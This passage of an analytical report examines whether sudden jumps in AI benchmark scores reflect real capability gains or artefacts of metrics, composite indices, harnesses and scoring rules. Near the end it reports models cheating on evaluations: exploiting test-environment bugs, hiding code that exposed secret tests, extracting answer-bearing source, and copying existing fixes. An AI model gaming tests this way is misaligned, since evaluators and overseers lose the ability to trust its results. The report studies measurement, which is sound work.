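The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test may not show the early progress, because a model with a step accuracy of 0.80 has an 88% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, performance leapt. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly. Testing on more questions also showed that even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict scoring.

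They could not query most of the other model families, so they reanalysed published BIG-bench results. More than 92% of the leaps Wei had annotated by hand occurred under two metrics. One gives a point only if the correct option gets the highest probability, and the other only if the output matches the target text exactly. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the smoothly improving tasks used the same two metrics. If most BIG-bench tasks used them, most leaps would occur under them whatever the cause.

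A second check is more convincing because it kept the models and tasks the same. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

They also created leaps on purpose in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A network that read handwritten digits showed the same effect when it got credit only for reading every digit in a group correctly.

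Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six tasks where LaMDA's accuracy leapt, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling as small models grew, while accuracy stayed near chance. But they called scoring an incomplete explanation at best, partly because scores on three tasks that required written answers still leapt under metrics that give partial credit. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this argument by showing that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

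Multiple comparisons may also explain some leaps. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which multiply to 88,000 combinations (their paper says about a million).

They claim that some reported sudden gains in language models' abilities were products of the analysis, but they don't rule out real ones. They also accept that people may care about an all-or-nothing result. A 30-step calculation with one wrong step can be useless, so going from 21% to 74% correct may be a big practical change even if the underlying skill improved gradually.

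All-or-nothing scoring can make one modest improvement between releases look like many large ones. If a new model's step accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.99 on every kind of work, its scores on 30-step tasks in coding, law and research will all rise by more than 50 points, while scores on three-step tasks will rise by 11. The improvement is shared across domains, but the scoring exaggerates its size. Analysts can roughly undo the distortion by taking the 30th root of the score on a 30-step task, which turns 21% back into a step accuracy of 0.95. This assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is not strictly true.

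### When averaging hides leaps, and when it does not

Single tasks can leap while their average rises smoothly if the leaps happen at different model sizes. Suppose a model's size doubles ten times, and each of 100 tasks leaps from 0 to 100 points at a randomly chosen doubling. About ten tasks leap at each doubling, give or take three, so the average usually rises by about 7 to 13 points. If 40 of the tasks instead depend on one skill and leap together, the average rises by about 46 points at that doubling and by about 6 at each of the others.

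ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 134 long tasks, with three 12-hour runs per task. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs, but every model's average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The error of the fit shrank steadily as the researchers averaged more tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. However, the experiment varied working time instead of model size, and the fitted quantity was the best score so far, which can never fall and is therefore easier to fit closely.

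An average over many tasks can also leap. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better on average than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The 57 subjects share a question format, and a model that can't handle the format fails all of them. An average over many metrics is therefore smooth only if the metrics' leaps have separate causes.

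### Leaps that survive a change of metric

Since 2024, several groups have found sudden gains that remain under continuous metrics, where a slightly better answer gets a slightly better score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems and a Chinese version of the same problems. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

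For the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The evidence is mixed, because the Brier score began to improve before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean a better grasp of the task. The curves bend at the threshold and then rise gradually rather than leap. Someone who counts jumps could still be misled, because four benchmarks in two languages began to rise at the same point while the loss fell as usual. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found something similar in an artificial memory task, where models of different sizes changed behaviour at about the same loss.

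Luck in training can also cause real leaps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, each with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting values. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result leapt from failure to success, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error.

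Suppose a model's probability of learning some skill is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes. A developer that trains one model per size will usually see a single switch from failure to success, and the size at which it happens will depend on chance.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They replaced the final layers of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba with random values, then continued its training 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't produce answers in the required format. At 10%, the models split into two groups. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least around 25%, the score expected from guessing. At the 10% mixture, the models' loss on MMLU questions also fell into clusters, but their overall training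 loss did not. Two models can therefore have similar broad averages when only one of them has a given skill.

Research on what happens inside the network also supports this. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, using copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps. The jump came at a different time in each run, and earlier on average in larger models. In some runs of the smaller models, it never came.

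Baherwani and colleagues then imposed the later network's attention patterns on 16 attention heads in the earlier one. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. This recovered most of the jump, so the earlier network was missing a specific mechanism. The result is strong evidence that abrupt learning is real in small models, but the largest model tested had 410 million parameters, and GPT-3 is more than 400 times larger. The main tests also used single prompts. A benchmark averages over many questions, and if the model learns to answer them at different times, the benchmark score will rise more smoothly than the probability of answering any one question correctly.

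*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claimed leap as stronger if it survives checks of the metric, the subset of questions, the prompt and the mechanism inside the model. The Pythia results pass the metric and mechanism checks. Hardly any leap on a public leaderboard has undergone all four, and nobody outside the developer can check the mechanism in a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

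Two papers try to forecast leaps. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to benchmark questions, fits one curve to accuracy across model sizes and amounts of hint, and uses it to predict how larger models will do. With enough hints, a model that would otherwise score zero gets some questions right, so some of its progress can be measured. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) extrapolates scores only on tasks that follow predictable curves, then uses them to infer scores on the other tasks.

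### Why releases are harder to interpret

In a scaling study, a leap has few possible causes besides size, scoring and luck, but successive releases also differ in their training data, design and later training. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many parameters did not. The PaLM model also used slightly less training computation than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data, including more code and more languages, may explain the result, but say that testing every difference between the models would be too expensive. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more and better-filtered text.

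These other changes matter much more for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models normally reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of pretraining computation. This limit was fitted to earlier models and checked on later ones. On four benchmarks it held, and the share of later models that stayed under it was within 2% of what was expected. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so later models did better with the same computation. A scaling study from 2022 would have forecast mathematics scores poorly, but scores on most of the other benchmarks well.

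Prompts can also change between releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people asked them to work step by step. This benefit can depend on model size. In the results Wei and colleagues collected, asking for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. A release that combines a larger model with a new prompting method can therefore improve sharply on tasks where either change alone would have helped little.

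Luck in training is harder to rule out for a released model than for a small one, because developers rarely pay to train a full-size model more than once. If a model learned a skill by chance during training, running the benchmark again would still confirm the leap, because the model really has the skill. Only training it again would show that it might have failed to learn the skill. A leap by one release on one task is therefore weak evidence about what the next model will do.

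The smooth averages in scaling studies come from models built in much the same way. They give little reason to expect a smooth average when a developer introduces a new kind of training, which is when a broad jump seems most likely.

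## What composite indices can detect, and how often they raise false alarms

Averaging over many tasks works in a scaling study because every model takes the same tests. This doesn't work over several years of releases, because benchmarks saturate (scores get so close to the maximum that better models no longer stand out) and new ones replace them. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have few tests in common. A composite index handles this by estimating one score per model from whichever benchmarks that model has taken.

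Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published the method used for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in December 2025. They also simulated how quickly such an index would detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress and how often it would raise a false alarm.

### How the index is built

The method assumes that three numbers determine every score:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

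Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. Models can still be compared despite the missing scores, as long as the benchmarks have some models in common. If GPT-4 took an old exam and a harder one, its two results show how much harder the second exam is. A newer model that took only the harder exam can then be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues dropped models with fewer than four scores, and Epoch AI still uses that minimum.

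The scale is arbitrary, because predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every C and D, or if you double every α and halve every C and D. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty (D) of 0 and a slope (α) of 1. The public index, which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale is roughly 24 points on the public index.

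Some benchmarks affect the estimate of a model's capability more than others. Near the top or bottom of the S-curve, a large change in capability barely moves the score, so the score carries little information. With the paper's fitting method, a score of 95% has about 1/28 of the influence of a score of 50% on a benchmark with the same slope. Steeper benchmarks also have more influence, so if a model scores 50% on two benchmarks, the one with twice the slope has four times the influence.

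Ho and colleagues found that the frontier, defined as models that set a new record on release, rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### Why steady progress can look like a leap

Suppose capability rises by exactly 0.55 units every year. The table shows the best model's scores on three benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes.

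| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 4 | Score if α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 25% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 2 | −0.55 | 37% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | +0.55 | 63% | 90% | 98.8% |

On the benchmark with a slope of 4, the third year's gain of 0.55 units lifts the score from 10% to 50%. On the benchmark with a slope of 8, the same gain lifts it from about 1% to 50%, after two years in which the models appeared to have no ability. A year later that benchmark has saturated. The rate of progress has not changed, but anyone who forecast that benchmark's scores from the first two years would have recorded a very large jump.

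If six benchmarks have slopes near 8 and similar difficulties, all six will leap in the same year. Similar difficulties are likely in practice, because people who build benchmarks aim them just beyond what current models can do. Such a cluster can occur without any acceleration, even if it spans several domains.

Converting scores to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), removes the distortion, because the formula makes log-odds rise in a straight line. With a slope of 4, they rise by about 2.2 every year, whether the score goes from 1% to 10% or from 50% to 90%. The conversion needs reliable scores near zero, though, and on a test of 100 questions a score of 1% is a single right answer.

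The index can distinguish a steep benchmark from fast progress only after models of different strengths have scored in the benchmark's middle range. Claims of a jump often rest on the newest and hardest benchmarks, but Ho and colleagues warn that most scores on these are still near zero, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

### Planting an acceleration in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested how well the index detects acceleration by simulating data with a known acceleration. In their example, about 600 models appear over ten years, and each is scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at the old rate. The researchers added random noise and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

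They then ran the analysis as if the data were real. They estimated each model's capability from its scores, kept only the frontier models, and fitted a trend with one breakpoint, placed where the fit was best. They counted a slope ratio above a threshold as an acceleration.

With moderate noise, detecting a twofold acceleration took two to three months, and larger accelerations took about as long. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

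Ho and colleagues also simulated data with no acceleration, and the method still detected one 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record). They conclude that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm. Epoch AI says in its summary for general readers that the method can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up, but leaves out the false-alarm rate.

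Ho and colleagues do not break the 38% down by cause, but a large part of it is probably that two or three months after a suspected break, the new slope rests on very few models. If four frontier models come out a month apart, and each one's estimated capability has a random error of 0.1 units, the standard error of the slope through them is 0.54 units a year, about as large as the trend of 0.55. Even if the old slope were known exactly, the new one would look at least twice as steep by chance about 15% of the time. After a full year of monthly releases, the standard error would be only 0.09, and the slope would almost never appear to double by chance.

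The method also searches for the best-fitting break date, which adds false alarms. It then compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold, however uncertain the ratio is. Jaffe and Sherburn generate cut-offs from histories with no break, and that approach could work here too. An analyst could raise the threshold until the simulated false-alarm rate fell to 5%, though this would slow detection.

A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a single alarm weak evidence. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 10% probability of an acceleration to about 23%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the alarm would raise it to 69%.

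The simulations also don't test whether the index would mistake a coding improvement for a broad one, which is the main difficulty in identifying a broad jump. Ho and colleagues use "narrow" for an acceleration that only some models undergo, not one confined to some domains. In their artificial data, one capability determines a model's score on every benchmark, as the index assumes, so the simulations show how quickly the index registers a broad acceleration.

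A narrow jump could easily raise a composite index as much as a broad one. Suppose a new model takes eight equally informative benchmarks, four of them on coding. It is exactly on trend on the other four, but on coding it performs like a model one unit more capable. The fit settles roughly halfway between, so the index rises 0.5 units above trend, equivalent to 11 months of ordinary progress. A half-unit improvement on all eight benchmarks would give the same result. The two cases differ only in the individual scores, where a coding specialist beats the index's predictions on coding and falls short of them elsewhere.

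### The break in 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on real models released since 2023, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. Before the break, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year, and afterward it rose by 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95. That is just below their threshold of 2, so by their rule the method did not detect an acceleration. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

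The threshold is a round number, and missing it by 0.05 means little. Later data and other measures are better evidence of whether the break was real. The most useful of these measures is METR's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Source | Measure | Time of change | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
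| Ho and colleagues | Index in the paper | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, with data from December 2021 | April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| METR, as cited by Ho and colleagues | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 1.75 |

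The first three rows use largely the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures. METR's measure is more independent because it uses METR's own tasks and method. But those tasks are mostly software work, which the index also includes, and across the models that have both measures, capability on the index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. Estimates of the acceleration in METR's time horizons also vary. Epoch AI put it at 40%, starting in October 2024.

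The third row separates reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, from models that do not. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break that Ho and colleagues found. The gap probably arose because the new models were a step up as well as the start of a faster trend, and a trend line that can change slope but not jump has to start bending early to reach the higher scores. On the ECI, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record holder from June, a gain that would have taken ten months at 8 points a year.

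Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a break and an exponential, to the early part of four records and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The records were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. On the first three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

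This is much stronger evidence than the single break in the original paper, because it tests each curve on data not used to fit it. It is good evidence that something sped up in 2024, but weak evidence that the change was broad. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers had focused their reinforcement learning. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break in its trend would have been hard to detect.

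More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, higher than the trend of reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. In Epoch AI's table of earlier scores, 13 reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line through their scores reaches about 168 in early November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly 6 points above the trend. The 13 scores lie so close to the line that the forecast error is only about 1.4 points, so the gap is more than 4 times the forecast error.

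That would count as a jump under almost any cut-off, but the 174 and the older scores may not be on quite the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute switched the index to a new Bayesian method a week before the newsletter came out. The 90% intervals for recent frontier models also extend about 3 points in each direction. Even a real jump in the index does not show how many domains contributed to it.

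### One number for a jagged model

Two models can have the same index score and very different abilities. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

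The argument for composite indices is that a single number predicts most scores well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results was 0.81. Benchmark scores also have one large principal component, which supports the same view. But much of that fit comes from differences between strong and weak models, so a single number can fit well without showing whether the newest model has improved only at coding or at everything.

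Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. A gap between the two scores that opens at one release suggests a narrow jump. These indices cannot show that models as a whole have become better at mathematics than at other things, because Epoch scales every domain to the same level.

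How much each domain counts also depends on how many benchmarks cover it, since splitting a benchmark in two doubles its weight. Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit the index to answers on individual questions, which would remove the problem, but many benchmarks publish only averages. Instead they refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping a random set of benchmarks. The frontier's rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, close to the original estimate. This shows that the yearly rate does not depend on a few benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 break, and randomly removing benchmarks does not remove a bias they all share.

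### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis's forum essay *General capability* (2026) raises a more serious objection based on such a bias. People build benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their time. Around 2024, new benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to train reasoning models on similar tasks. Adding those benchmarks tilts the index towards what the new models do best, so a narrow improvement registers as a gain in general capability.

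Lewis notes that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which gives them more than twice the influence under the paper's fitting method when a model scores about 50% on both. He also sees WeirdML as a rough control, because it is a single benchmark with a moderate slope and its make-up did not change in 2024. WeirdML shows no acceleration.

Lewis argues that METR's acceleration could have a similar origin. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are short, single software actions, and most of the rest are longer, multi-step jobs. Jobs that require every step to succeed have steep success curves, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scoring makes scores leap, but METR fits one slope to all of a model's results. Steady progress would then look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, and METR's trend does steepen at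 about that point. If he is right, the two measures share a distortion, so they do not confirm each other.

The argument is more convincing for METR than for the ECI, because the ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. Steep new benchmarks therefore do not make progress look faster unless the slopes are wrong or the new benchmarks favour particular models. Lewis himself calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

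Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with estimates from ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress, but random groupings often produced a difference that large (the average p-value was 0.22). This is mild reassurance that developers do not train models for specific tests or report only the good results. It does not address Lewis's point, because a benchmark that no developer reports can still test the skills that developers train.

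### A scale without natural units

Calling progress faster or slower assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal improvements. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this is true only because of the S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic function makes the steps from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% equal gains in capability. The data don't require this, and another curve would space the models differently.

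Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did (R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864). They present this as a sign that the results are robust, and the ranking of models probably is. But we cannot tell from the scores which spacing is right, and the size of an acceleration depends on the spacing.

The apparent size of a jump can depend heavily on the unit. Lewis gives METR's time horizons as 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later. In minutes, that gain is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is about 1.3 doublings. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 gained 5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Lewis regards the comparison in minutes as absurd and takes it as a reason not to treat time horizons as a direct measure of capability.

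The lack of a unit matters more for long trends than for single releases. Smoothly stretching part of a scale can turn a straight trend into a curve over several years, so the ratio of 1.95 depends on the choice of scale. Stretching has much less effect on a comparison between one release and the few just before it, because a short section of a smooth curve is nearly straight. A model that gains four times as much as each of its recent predecessors will stand out on any smoothly related scale, unless its score depends on a benchmark where scores have only just begun to rise.

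A high score may mean little for work outside the tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. It reports that none of the six, including the two that lead the index, met its standard for an employee.

### Four axes instead of one

A 2026 Bayesian extension of the index tries to fix the jaggedness problem by giving each model four capabilities and each benchmark a separate loading on each capability. Its developers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The extension predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one axis. In principle, it can distinguish a rise on one axis from a rise on all four, which the ordinary index cannot do.

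Models had taken only 6% of the possible tests, too few to determine four capabilities for each model. Without added assumptions, repeated runs settled on different axes. The developers therefore assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last, by a larger amount when more time has passed between them. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic axis. No frontier model had taken the benchmarks that mainly define the legacy axis, so the newest models' positions on that axis come from the assumptions.

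The assumption about model families makes a real jump look smaller until more results arrive. A new model usually has few scores, so the fit pulls its estimates towards the gain expected from its predecessors. This reduces false alarms but also delays detection when speed matters most.

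## Repeat measurements: jumps that come from the test and not the model

A composite index takes every score as given, but a score depends on the model and also on the test software, the marking rule, the questions, and luck. If any of these other factors changes between two releases, the difference between their scores combines the change in the test with the change in the model. The cleanest way to separate them is to measure one model twice and change only the test.

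### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% and at 99.9% on the same set of games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

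The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, a step called compaction.

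The headline scores also used different reasoning settings, "max" on the Standard harness and "high" on the adapter. With both at "high", Astra scored 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, so changing the harness alone added 45 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning switched off still scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

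OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

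A restrictive harness can therefore hide an ability that a model already has, and changing the harness can then make that ability look new. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW says its own launch coverage made the same comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims an even larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a score of 99.95% using the Strands harness against an official 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's paired runs because Strands is reporting on its own product.

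ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it applies equally to all companies, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that its products use. Either choice is reasonable as long as the old and new models are tested the same way. But the Standard harness heavily rewards note-taking. ARC Prize noticed that Astra kept unusually precise notes in a compact, code-like shorthand, so part of its gain on that harness may come from better note-taking.

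### A leap on one benchmark beside a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose very quickly even with the harness held fixed. The best model at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, according to a revised version of ARC Prize's launch paper. The table lists official scores alongside the ECI. The ECI values come from Epoch AI, with Astra's taken from its September 2026 page on that model.

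| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, official score | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 167 |

The straight line through the record-setting reasoning models predicts an index score of about 165 at Astra's release. Astra scored nearly 2 points higher, or 1.3 forecast errors, which is below the cut-off of 2 forecast errors for a jump. The index therefore stayed near its trend even though one benchmark rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about half a year.

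A steep benchmark curve, which turns steady progress into a leap in the score, could be part of the explanation. From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the log-odds of the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 5.8, while the ECI rose by 12 points, or about half a unit on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. If general capability explained the whole rise, the benchmark's slope would have to be nearly 12, far steeper than most. There is some reason to expect a steep curve here, because ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

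The other explanation is that developers improved the particular skills that these games need. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Sol and Opus 5 are 22 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 and only half a point apart on the ECI, but the 90% interval for each model's ECI score extends roughly 3 points in both directions. With a slope of 12, a difference of about 3 ECI points would be enough to separate 7.8% from 30.2%.

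ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". That is a fair description of its ARC-AGI-3 result, and the harness doesn't explain the jump away. But ARC-AGI-3 is only one metric, so the result is limited evidence of a broad jump. Astra's ECI is close to trend, which is evidence against a large shift across many domains, although an index built mostly from other kinds of test could be slow to reflect a new skill.

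### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and reported that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its usual harness (METR, 2026). Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

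The estimate depends on how these attempts count.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Sol's public release. So Sol made either no advance on that model or a very large one, depending on the rule.

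Counting cheating as success credits a model with work it didn't do, which can create a false jump. Counting it as failure can hide a real jump, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval was so wide.

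METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That is sensible for judging risk, but a conclusion that relies on the trend isn't independent evidence that Sol was on trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The ECI is a more independent check, and Sol's score of 161.1 was slightly below the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a month earlier.

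A fourth measurement, on the same tasks with the loopholes closed, would have been more useful. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Hyrax (2026) reports that 63% of the successes of Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting came from finding the existing fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

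If Cursor had marked every copied fix as a failure, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% (0.37 × 87.1). It scored 73% in the rerun, so it could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Some of the 14-point fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the web. Neither counting copied fixes as failures nor counting them as successes would have given a score close to 73%, and METR's simple rules may be just as far off for Sol.

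### When the questions are wrong

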